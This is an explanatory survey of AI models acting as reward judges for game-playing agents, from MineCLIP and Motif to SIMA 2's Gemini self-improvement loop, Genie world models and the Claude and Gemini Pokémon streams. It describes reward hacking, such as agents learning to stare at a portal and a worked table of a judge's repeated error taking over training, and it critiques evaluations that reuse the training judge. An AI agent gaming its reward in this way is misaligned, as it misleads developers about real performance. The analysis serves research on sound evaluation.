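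Four other tasks, such as finding a portal to the Nether (Minecraft's underworld), had no such confirmation, and MineCLIP supplied the only reward. With the raw probability as the reward, an agent could learn to stare at the object without going closer. A portal in the middle of the screen looks a lot like a video about finding a portal, and the agent earned the reward at every step it kept looking.

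Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the change in probability, $r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$. If the probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 when the portal comes into view, the agent earns 0.5 once and nothing for continuing to look at it. The rewards over an attempt add up to the final probability minus the first one. This formula ruined training on the animal tasks, as the last column shows, so the researchers had to choose the formula based on the kind of task.

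MineCLIP needed its Minecraft videos. Agents that trained on the original CLIP's scores never succeeded at any of the eight animal and combat tasks, perhaps because Minecraft's blocky creatures look so unlike real ones. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, worked in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, where CLIP-type models did well enough without extra training. They also turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward:

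$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'} \exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(o)$ is the embedding of the image, $g(l)$ is the embedding of the goal, and the sum runs over the goal and the other descriptions $l'$. The setting $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count, and $\beta$ is the threshold. Suppose the image has a similarity of 0.30 with the goal and 0.25 with each of two other descriptions. If $\tau$ is 0.01, $p$ is about 0.99, and the agent gets its reward.

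This number measures only whether the goal fits the image better than the alternatives do, so an image that matches none of the descriptions can still pass if the goal is the closest match. The wording of the goal also matters. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]", and Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows.

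### Goals and preferences from a language model

MineCLIP scores goals that people wrote. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model suggest the goals as well. Their method, ELLM, describes the character's surroundings to Codex, an OpenAI model, and prompts it for things to do next. The agent plays Crafter, the simpler survival game that the *Mars* tests used. After each action, software writes a caption of what happened, and ELLM compares the caption with the suggested goals:

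$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta(c, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta(c, g) = \frac{E(c)\cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(c)\rVert\,\lVert E(g)\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the caption, $g_i$ is one of the goals, $E$ turns text into an embedding, and $T$ is a threshold. If Codex suggests "drink water" and "chop tree", and the agent drinks, the first goal should match closely and earn a reward. ELLM removes goals the agent has already reached in that game, so it can't earn the reward by drinking all day.

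About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game. Another 14% didn't suit the situation, 16% made no sense, and 5% broke the game's rules. The bad suggestions probably did little harm, because an agent can't earn a reward for an event that never happens. Judging success in ELLM is also easy, because the captions normally come from the game's internal data. The judge only compares two pieces of text, without having to tell from an image whether the agent drank.

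*Motif*, by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), has no list of goals at all. It trains agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game that reports many events in short text messages, such as the death of a monster. Meta's Llama 2 reads pairs of messages and picks the one that it rates as better for a player, or neither. The researchers then train a small network $r_\phi$ to give each message a score that agrees with these choices:

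$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)} + e^{r_\phi(b)}}$$

If message $a$ scores 2 and message $b$ scores 1, the formula predicts that Llama 2 prefers $a$ about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions match its actual choices as well as possible. The agent then learns from

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} \quad \text{if } r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

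where $N(m)$ counts how often message $m$ has appeared in the current game and $\beta$ sets how fast repeats lose value. The cut-off $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which tend to be noisy.

In Motif, Llama 2 evaluates game events to provide a reward, but it never chooses a move. Klissarov and colleagues reason that evaluating an event is often easier than producing it. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon to collect points and met monsters it was too weak to fight, while Motif's agent killed more monsters and survived longer. With both rewards combined, the agent found the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made real progress on that task without human demonstrations.

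Combining the rewards had a drawback, which the paper calls misalignment by composition. A learned reward can produce sensible play by itself, but adding it to a task's reward can produce an agent that no longer does the task as intended. Checking each reward separately would not catch this.

### Reward programs

A language model can also write the reward as code. In Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, GPT-4 receives a task description and the simulator's source code for a robot task, and returns a program that computes the reward. One of these programs, for a robot hand that has to turn an object, reduces to

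$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\, r_{\text{speed}}$$

The first term is near 1 when the object faces the right way, the second is near 1 when a fingertip is close to the object, and the third penalizes spinning the object too fast. A reader can see from the formula that a hand that only touches the object collects about 0.3 per step out of a possible 0.8, a kind of weakness nobody could find by reading MineCLIP's weights.

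GPT-4's first attempts often don't work well, so Eureka generates 16 reward programs at a time and trains an agent on each. It then returns the best program to GPT-4 with a record of how each reward term changed during training, and asks for improvements. With five rounds per run and five runs, Eureka generates up to 400 programs per task. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

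The comparison somewhat favours Eureka. Ma and colleagues compared it with human experts using the fitness function, the same measure of success that Eureka had used to choose its programs, whereas the experts' rewards were fixed in advance. The task designers also supplied the fitness function, so Eureka turns a known test of success into a reward that is easier to learn from. It can't determine whether a haunted house is finished unless someone has already written a test for that.

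### Yes or no

The most direct method is to ask a model whether the agent succeeded. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind model that reads images and video, on attempts that people had labelled. The model receives eight frames and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" and answers yes or no. The team called the method SuccessVQA and tested it in a simulated house, on a real robot and on videos of people. In the first two settings, it handled new wording and changed scenes better than judges built for each setting, but the videos of people were harder.

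In the simulated house, SuccessVQA splits each attempt into clips and counts the attempt as a success if the model labels any clip a success. Longer failed attempts are therefore more likely to be counted as successes. If the model mislabels 5% of clips from failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, a failed three-clip attempt passes 14% of the time and a failed ten-clip attempt passes 40% of the time. For the robot tasks, SuccessVQA uses a stricter rule, in which the first clip has to show failure and the last one success.

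Voyager's judge, a separate GPT-4 call known as the critic, also gives a yes-or-no verdict. Wang and colleagues recorded one of its mistakes in a task to defeat a spider. The character had spider string in its inventory, which spiders drop when they die, but the critic didn't count the string as evidence that the character had won.

A mistake of this kind wastes rounds and can put a finished task on the list of failures, though the curriculum may propose the task again. The opposite mistake lasts longer, because the scaffold stores a program that doesn't match its description. Neither mistake changes any weights, and a person can find either one in the text and delete it.

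The critic cannot see, which also limits the goals Voyager can take on and is why building is banned. When people replaced the critic and commented on what they saw, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal.

### What a judge's mistakes do in training

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task and succeeds in 10% of them. The judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, so it accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures. One third of the 135 accepted attempts are failures. In general, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

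$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate, $a$ is the rate at which the judge accepts successes, and $b$ is the rate at which it accepts failures.

The simplest way to use these verdicts is to train the agent to imitate the accepted attempts. MineCLIP's training included a similar step, in which the agent learned to imitate its own attempts that had earned unusually high rewards. What the agent learns this way depends on which failures the judge accepts as successes.

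If the judge's mistakes are random, training still works. Each round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the agent goes from 1 success per 9 failures to 2 successes per failure, and then to 36. The accepted failures have little in common, and most of them disappear in the next round.

But if the 45 accepted failures were all of one kind, such as staring at the portal, and the judge accepted that behaviour every time, it would accept staring more reliably than real success. Staring would then make up a larger share of the agent's attempts in every round. The table shows both cases, assuming that the agent reproduces exactly the mixture of attempts that the judge accepted.

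| Rounds of training | Random mistakes: real success | Random mistakes: accepted by the judge | One repeated mistake: real success | One repeated mistake: accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 67% | 62% | 67% | 93% |
| 2 | 97% | 88% | 64% | 94% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 90% | 49% | 95% |

After eight rounds, the agent that learned to stare has a higher acceptance rate than the one that learned the task, so a developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would pick the wrong agent. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward keeps rising while real performance falls.

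In real training, an agent may never find the behaviour that its judge wrongly rewards, or its developers may notice and change the reward, as Fan and colleagues did. But the judge's overall error rate before training is the same whether or not the agent ends up exploiting those errors, so that rate alone can't predict which will happen.

### How accurate the judges are

Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of the four tasks that had no automatic check. It had F1 scores between 97 and 100, where F1 combines the share of accepted attempts that are real successes with the share of successes that are accepted. On YouTube clips of more complicated activities, it scored 95.9 for riding a minecart, 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house. A judge that accepts everything scores 66.7 on a test set that is half successes, so MineCLIP's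 judgments of houses may have been close to useless.

A test with equal numbers of successes and failures also makes a judge look better than it will be in training. The judge in the example above would score 92 on such a test, and only about 5% of the attempts it accepted would be failures. Early in training, when most of the agent's attempts fail, a third of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

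The results on those four tasks have a further problem, because MineCLIP was used both to reward the agents during training and to judge whether the trained agents had succeeded. The reported 97.6% success rate for laying carpet may therefore include cases where agents had learned to satisfy MineCLIP without laying carpet.

Baumli and colleagues avoided this by using the simulator's true record of success only for evaluation, not training. The imperfect judge's reward consistently differed from true success, but the two rose together. They saw no reward hacking in the training they were able to run, though longer training might have produced some. Larger judges, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, were more accurate than smaller ones, and agents trained on their rewards did better at the real task.

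These figures are from 2022 and 2023, and the models tested are far weaker than current ones. In 2025, VoyagerVision's automatic checker, which ran on GPT-4o, still passed two incorrect pyramids in a test where the agent built 18 structures correctly. *SIMA 2*, also from 2025, argues that models like Gemini now understand video well enough to be a plausible general source of reward, and it uses Gemini to score whole recordings of play. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but when successes are rare, failures can still make up much of what they accept. If an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and a judge accepts every success and only 1% of failures, about half of the accepted attempts will be failures.

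### One model's judgement in another model's weights

Voyager needs its critic during play and finds far fewer items without it. MineCLIP, Motif's Llama 2 and Eureka's GPT-4 are used only in training, so whatever they contributed to the agent's goal pursuit is in the agent's weights.

In Motif, little of the language model's reasoning reaches the agent. Llama 2 writes out background knowledge about NetHack before it compares two messages, but the small reward network learns only from Llama 2's final choices, and the agent learns only from that network's scores. Llama 2's preference for a message about killing a monster may reflect some information about why that helps a player, but the agent ends up with a tendency to do whatever produces such messages, whether or not the reason applies.

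The tendency an agent acquires may also differ from what the judge was meant to assess. An agent trained on MineCLIP's raw probabilities could acquire a disposition to look at portals, even though it was instructed to find one and go in. Both dispositions earn rewards in the early steps, so the agent would behave the same way with either one until it stopped walking instead of entering the portal.

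This kind of training doesn't by itself give an agent flexible goals. Fan and colleagues gave an agent trained on 12 tasks a new one, hunting a pig, and it succeeded 1.3% of the time. MineCLIP could score the new goal immediately, because it can compare any sentence with a video. After further training on MineCLIP's reward, the agent reached 46%, while an agent trained from scratch with the same amount of practice stayed at zero. Some of the first agent's initial failure may have been a lack of skill, since it had never practised on pigs.

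Agents can keep some flexibility if they receive the goal as an input. Du, Watkins and colleagues trained ELLM agents both with and without this input. One version receives the suggested goals as an embedding, so it can learn to act on them. The other receives only a view and a description of the game, and must learn useful habits from the rewards alone. If this second agent chops a tree, the tendency must come from its weights, because its input contains no goal. Baumli and colleagues also gave their agents a goal as text, and tested them on goals held out of training. The text selects the goal, while the ability to act on it comes from training on the judge's verdicts.

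Klissarov and colleagues steered Motif's agents toward different styles of play by changing the prompt that Llama 2 received when it compared messages. Changes to that prompt affect the agent only through training, whereas editing the goal in JARVIS-1's prompt changes the agent's next plan. To give a finished Motif agent a different goal, a developer would have to collect new preferences, fit a new reward network and train the agent again.

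## Self-improvement and training in generated worlds

Google DeepMind tried to automate further training for SIMA 2 so that the agent could learn an unfamiliar game without more recordings of people playing. This required choosing tasks for the agent and judging how well it did them, two problems that, according to *SIMA 2*, reinforcement learning research had largely avoided until recently. The rules of chess determine both the goal and the result, but those of a survival game do not, so the SIMA Team used Gemini to set tasks and score the agent's attempts.

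### Three models in a loop

The system consists of three Gemini models. A task setter writes an instruction that fits the current situation in the game, and SIMA 2 tries to carry it out. A reward model then receives the video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as a success. DeepMind trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process with the improved agent. In simplified form:

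```
repeat for several rounds:
    repeat many times:
        task  = task_setter(current situation, recent results)
        video = attempt(agent, task)
        score = reward_model(task, video)     # 0 to 100
        save the task, video and score
    agent = train(agent, saved attempts)
```

The SIMA Team do not specify how the scores enter the training. They could have the agent imitate only the successful attempts, or give high-scoring attempts more weight. Either way, the agent needs some good attempts to learn from. If SIMA 2 never put out a campfire, the saved videos would not show how to do it. This is probably one reason the team prompt the task setter for instructions that the agent can likely carry out from where it stands.

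SIMA 2's self-improvement loop runs without people writing tasks or scoring attempts, but people wrote the prompts for both jobs. The team adjusted the reward model's prompt until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. They can change what SIMA 2 practises by editing the task setter's prompt, or by giving the task setter the agent's latest scores so that it focuses on weak skills.

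Voyager's loop is similar, but it adds readable programs to a library. Practice changes SIMA 2's weights, so nobody can look up or remove an individual new skill.

### Which tasks are worth practising

Achievable tasks are easy to find, but many of them teach the agent nothing. One remedy is to measure learning progress, for example as the change in the agent's success rate on a task between an earlier period and now:

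$$\text{LP} = p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose an agent's success rate has stayed at 98% for opening the map and at zero for defeating a large monster, but has risen from 10% to 30% for crafting an axe. Its learning progress is zero for the map and the monster and 20 percentage points for the axe, so it should practise crafting.

An agent can make progress indefinitely on pointless variations, such as standing next to one tree and then the next. OMNI, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, addresses this with "models of human notions of interestingness", a phrase from its title. It uses a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing, to pick out the tasks that people would consider worth learning. OMNI-EPIC, from 2025, extends the approach to environments written in code, so the system can produce new places to practise as well as new tasks.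 Jeff Clune co-authored both papers, as well as VPT and SIMA 2.

The SIMA Team draw on this work and write that their task setter can track the agent's performance during a game and favour tasks that are interesting and likely to produce learning progress. But they don't compare it with random or hand-written tasks, so we can't tell how much Gemini's choices add. Voyager's poor results with random tasks are weak evidence here, because many of those tasks were impossible when Voyager received them. Choosing randomly among achievable tasks might work much better.

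In this design, a separate model and the text people write for it determine which tasks are worth doing. Practice makes SIMA 2 better at carrying out instructions, but a person or another system still has to supply them.

### A judge that rewards directedness

Besides task completion, the reward model's rubric includes directedness, which the SIMA Team define as not performing unnecessary actions. For example, an agent told to go to a rain collector might walk straight there and stop, or it might open a menu, pick some berries and circle a hut first. Both attempts complete the task, but the direct one should score higher, and training on the scores should make such attempts more common.

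The training signal therefore selects for behaviour that looks purposeful. Walking straight to a target could be a sign of a goal inside the network, since taking a short route usually requires knowing where the target is, but it can also be a habit. The robot arm, for example, reached directly for a bottle of salad dressing that was missing.

Rewarding directedness could also discourage exploration, which unfamiliar games require. SIMA 2 tended to fail in such games because it explored badly. A search includes many actions that look unnecessary once the agent has found its target, and a judge that marks down detours might penalize them. The team report no version trained without the directedness criterion, so its effect is unknown.

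### Practising in ASKA

The SIMA Team tried the loop in ASKA, one of the held-out games. They first replaced the task setter with a fixed set of tasks written by people, so that any improvement would have to come from training on scored attempts. The tasks included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, walking to a food silo and opening the menu of a workshop hut.

At first, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of these tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it reached the success threshold on all of them, and its average score rose above that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. It learned to find objects it had not encountered before, such as the rain collector, and to put out a campfire.

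These scores came from the same Gemini reward model that had supplied the training signal, so some of the gain may reflect what that model scores highly rather than better play, as may have happened with MineCLIP. The comparison with people is especially doubtful because the human players hadn't been trained on the rubric and may have lost points for looking around or hesitating. The team also scored the agent on the tasks it had practised, so the result doesn't show how it would do on others.

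The SIMA Team already had automatic tests for ASKA that don't involve Gemini, but it doesn't report how the agent did on these independent tests after its practice. The agent probably did improve, because the rise from under a quarter to the full set is large and putting out a campfire is easy to see on video, but by how much is uncertain.

The other experiment used the whole loop, including the task setter, and measured the result differently. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is very different from those in SIMA 2's training games. The task setter focused its tasks on this skill until the agent learned it.

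A person then directed the agent through the game's technology tree, the chain of items that leads to summoning a first villager. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of improved skill than the fixed-set scores, because the agent could not have built a shelter just by satisfying a lenient judge.

But it is weak evidence that the agent pursues long-term goals. The person chose each step, so the hour-long goal was theirs, and the agent carried out a series of shorter instructions. The comparison between the three agents also depends on each receiving equally good directions, and the team don't describe how they ensured this.

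*SIMA 2* describes the agent as learning new skills "from scratch", which is true only in the sense that it had no recordings of people playing ASKA. It started with Gemini's knowledge and training in ten other environments. The paper doesn't report whether practice in ASKA made the agent worse at the games it already knew.

### A world that does not know the goal

Commercial games are limited in number, and DeepMind needs a licence for each one. A world model could generate an endless supply of new places for agents to practise. Clune proposed in 2019 that a neural network might serve as a universal environment, generating any kind of world for an agent to keep learning in.

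*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes DeepMind's model of the same name, which turns a text description into a scene a player can move through at 24 frames per second. The model has no stored map of the scene. It generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the player's actions. If the player walks past some trees and comes back, the model has to infer from earlier frames where the trees stood. Its visual memory goes back about a minute, or 1,440 frames. Small errors tend to accumulate because each new frame builds on the ones before it.

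The whole arrangement can be written in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} x_{t+1} &\sim W(\,\cdot \mid w,\ x_{1:t},\ a_{1:t}) && \text{(world)} \\ a_t &\sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\ x_{1:t}) && \text{(agent)} \\ s &= R(g,\ x_{1:T}) && \text{(reward model)} \end{aligned}$$

Here $w$ is the description of the world, $x_{1:t}$ are the frames up to time $t$, $a_{1:t}$ are the actions so far, $g$ is the goal and $s$ is the score for a finished attempt of $T$ frames. The goal is an input to the agent and the reward model but not to the world model. Parker-Holder and Fruchter emphasise this in their account of an early test, in which a version of SIMA pursued various goals by sending navigation actions to Genie 3, and Genie 3 continued the scene according to those actions.

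This separation helps locate goal pursuit, because if the agent reaches its target, the world model did not deliberately steer it there. But the target can influence the world indirectly. Somebody has to describe a world where the goal is possible, so a search for a lollipop will normally take place somewhere that sells them. Genie 3 also has to generate whatever the agent has not yet seen. If it fills the unseen parts of a shop with plausible contents, a lollipop might appear because the agent walked to a likely shelf, which would make searching easier than in a game with fixed objects.

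### From city streets to red mushrooms

The SIMA Team used Genie 3 to test whether practice in some generated worlds helps in others. They trained SIMA 2 in urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store during training or reaching a red mushroom in the test. As in ASKA, SIMA 2 made attempts, the Gemini reward model scored them, and the team trained SIMA 2 on the results.

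The trained agent scored higher than the original on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. A 25-point gain could turn a clear failure at 30 into a success at 55. The trained agent also did better on most of the test tasks in natural scenes.

The gains in natural scenes are harder to explain as memorised routes, because the agent had not practised there. They are still weak evidence of better navigation, because the improvement was measured by Gemini's scores. If the agent had learned a habit that Gemini scores highly, such as moving briskly toward the centre of the screen, that habit would have raised its scores in a forest as well as in a street. The SIMA Team call the work a preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, which is fair.

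The range of tasks is probably narrow because of what Genie 3 can simulate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that agents can perform only a limited set of actions in its worlds, and that text is often legible only if the world's description includes it. An agent can practise walking to a mushroom in such a world, but could hardly practise using a crafting menu like the one that gave SIMA 2 trouble in ASKA.

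The table compares the three self-improvement experiments.

| Experiment | Source of the training tasks | Measure of the result |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed set | People | Gemini's scores on the practised tasks |
| ASKA, progression | Gemini task setter | Progress in the game, directed by a person |
| Genie 3 | Fixed set of tasks in city scenes | Gemini's scores on those tasks and on tasks in natural scenes |

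The SIMA Team present the task setter, agent, reward model and world model as parts of one open-ended process. But they describe using the task setter only in ASKA, and their Genie 3 experiment used a fixed list of tasks. A system that both generates its own worlds and chooses what to practise in them was therefore still a proposal in 2025.

### Genie 4

DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) highlight sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Users can also change the scene by typing while it runs.

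For training agents, the important question is how long a scene lasts. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. DeepMind had described Genie 3's worlds as largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of one minute, so the doubling probably refers to the memory. Google DeepMind's page *Genie 4* gives only "a few minutes" of continuous interaction and warns that details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions.

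That is enough time to practise walking to a landmark. SIMA 2 took up to an hour to build a shelter in ASKA. An agent could practise parts of such a task in separate scenes, but it could not learn from a mistake whose consequences appear half an hour later.

DeepMind also demonstrated Genie 4 with a planner. In a robotics example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and the software passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the scene runs. According to news.at's *Genie 4*, a Gemini-based agent receives images from the simulation, splits the goal into steps and checks its progress. In another demonstration, Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, plays draughts.

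This resembles the pairing of Gemini Pro with SIMA 2, except that the plan goes to the world model. The first line of the formula gains an input:

$$x_{t+1} \sim W(\,\cdot \mid w,\ c_{1:t},\ x_{1:t},\ a_{1:t})$$

where $c_{1:t}$ are the captions so far. In this example, the world model does receive the goal, one step at a time. If a caption reads "the arm picks up the pipette", Genie 4 may show the arm picking it up because the text describes it, whether or not any controller could have done so. Such a video can reveal whether the steps come in a sensible order. It is much weaker evidence that a robot could carry them out, and DeepMind's page doesn't specify whether a trained controller was also moving the robot.

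The captions also don't suit SIMA 2's kind of training. When the world model doesn't receive the goal, the agent can succeed only through its actions. If the world helps bring about the next step, the reward model could give a high score to an agent that did very little, and training would then reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing.

Training agents like SIMA in Genie 4 is still a proposal, and DeepMind's page gives no results for an agent trained there. Outside games, the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised world model for simulating traffic, according to Free Press Journal, which cites Wikipedia.

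TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raises a more basic objection, that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation. The Genie 3 experiment cannot settle this because its test worlds came from the same model as its training worlds. A better test would train an agent in generated worlds and then evaluate it in a game such as ASKA, where objects stay in place and software can check the result.

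## Observations of language models playing long games in public

SIMA 2 took up to an hour to build its shelter in ASKA, but language models have played for much longer in public. Since early 2025, several have spent weeks or months playing Pokémon games on the streaming site Twitch, where viewers closely record what goes wrong. The streams last long enough to show whether an agent still pursues its goal after days of play, though they are not experiments.

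Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical adventure games from the 1990s. The player catches and trains creatures, earns badges by beating eight gym leaders, solves boulder puzzles in a cave called Victory Road, and finally defeats the Elite Four and the champion. Unlike most of SIMA 2's games, Pokémon waits for the player's input, so a model can respond slowly without being penalized.

### Two streams and their scaffolds

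David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he says he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. According to Summify's automatic summary of a talk by Hershey, Claude could press buttons, write notes and use a navigation tool. The software also gave Claude reminders about the objective and some data from the game's memory. The notes could hold 8,000 tokens, and after 30 messages a summary replaced the conversation.

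The exact wording of Claude's goal isn't public. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outsider's description of the setup, notes that the stream never showed the system prompt, the text at the start of every call. Anthropic describes the prompt as mostly tips about the tools, with reminders such as telling Claude not to trust its own knowledge. The wording in circulation, "Your goal is to progress through the game", is Claude's guess.

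Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built Gemini Plays Pokémon, which *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The system prompt sets the goal of beating the game and instructs the model to explore. Gemini also keeps a written list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, plus extras such as contingency plans.

Zhang's scaffold turns data from the game's memory into text and records every explored tile on a map. Every 100 turns it replaces the detailed history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condenses the summaries. Two more copies of Gemini find routes and solve boulder puzzles when the main model calls them. Another copy, Guidance Gemini, reviews the play every 25 turns and points out mistakes.

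| Model | Game | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Several runs over more than a month, none finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished after 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished after 406.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Still stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then stuck for months |
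| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished in May 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Finished with all 16 badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crystal | Four badges in a race against Gemini 3 Pro |

A step is one round in which the model reasons and acts. People who followed the stream reported the Opus results in two posts on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*.

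### Days of work toward one subgoal

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a Fire-type creature and lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water types. The game does not require players to train before a rematch, but the model spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water types, by a total of about 25 levels. It then won the rematch.

The best evidence that Gemini can change how it pursues a goal came from a fault in the setup. On Cycling Road a slope pushes the player south, and two tiles can be left only by moving north. Zhang's software sent button presses too slowly for the player to climb out. Gemini got stuck on one of these tiles and tried walking, an escape rope and the move Dig, none of which worked. After four hours it used Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Comanici and colleagues point out that this trap cannot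 occur in the normal game, so Gemini could not have memorised the solution.

Claude's persistence is harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its *Visible extended thinking* used the model's progress in Pokémon to illustrate an ability to maintain focus and accomplish open-ended goals. Its successor Opus 4.5 did keep going, taking just over 50,000 steps for a single office building, Silph Co., after 29,000 for everything before it. The key it needed was lying on the floor, and for weeks it either ignored the key or mistook it for a character. Then it picked the key up, for no reason that viewers could identify.

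*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* concludes that a human with Claude's weaknesses would have given up much earlier. But a human can switch off the game, while Claude's scaffold calls the model again after every step, whatever happened in the last one. We therefore can't tell from the run whether the model won't give up or just has no way to stop.

Opus 4.5's handling of the Gold Teeth is a better sign of goal pursuit. The player has to trade this item for the ability to push boulders, and Opus 4.5 left it behind on its first visit. Much later, it worked out that it needed the item and used its notes to get back quickly. The loop kept it playing and the notes recorded the location, but the model had to work out that the teeth would let it push boulders.

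### Searching for an item that does not exist

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard needs an item called Tea, which does not exist in Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless concluded several times that it had to find the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

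The mistake came from the weights, since the model mixed up what it knew about the two versions. The scaffold could then make the mistake last. Once Gemini adds a false subgoal to its list, the subgoal reappears in later prompts, and the next summary can preserve it after the original reasoning is gone. Guidance Gemini reads the same text, so it may repeat the mistake instead of catching it. Comanici and colleagues name both goal-setting and Guidance Gemini as causes of such fixations. They call the worst cases "context poisoning", in which misinformation has spread through the goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo.

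The main goal never changed during the search. Gemini looked for the Tea only to open the way to the rest of the game, which was sensible given its false belief. The planners that failed under altered Minecraft recipes had the same problem, but they had no goal list that kept reintroducing the mistake.

For the second run, Zhang added an instruction to play like someone completely new to the game and to disregard earlier knowledge of it. Gemini then avoided several mistakes of this kind, so a sentence in the prompt could partly suppress a tendency from the weights. Comanici and colleagues suspect that the instruction also deprived Gemini of some useful knowledge.

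### Loops and deleted notes

When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so the goal was still in its context, but the many examples of its past actions seem to have outweighed the goal. Comanici and colleagues describe the observation as anecdotal.

Urgent needs had a similar effect. When its creatures were low on health, Gemini kept reasoning about healing them or escaping, and for stretches of play it stopped using the route-finding helper.

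Shortening the history helps, but it makes the model rely on notes that can be lost or wrong. According to a viewer who commented on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the floor switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. In the Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 kept writing mistakes into its notes and took 112,000 steps to find a key.

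The notes in these cases concerned how to reach the goal. The accounts describe no run in which a summary erased the goal of finishing the game. That is unlikely to happen, because the goal is in the system prompt, which stays in place while the software condenses what comes after it. The streams therefore show that a goal can last for months when software repeats it at every step. They do not show whether a model would keep the goal without the repetition, because nobody has removed it from the system prompt halfway through a run.

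### What one run can establish

Few of the runs in the table allow a clean comparison. The closest is the Pokémon Crystal race that Zhang describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, in which both models played in his scaffold. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro also beat the hidden boss, in a seven-hour final battle. The difference between the two models' results must come mostly from the weights, though with one run each, luck may have widened it. A difference in ability also doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was any less committed to finishing.

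Zhang changed the scaffold during the first Gemini run whenever difficulties came up. For example, he added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four Victory Road puzzles alone and its progress had slowed. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* reports that he also limited the use of escape items. When asked whether such interventions were cheating, he replied that the project was still in development (quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*). The second run had a fixed scaffold and took half the time, but it also used a newer version of the model.

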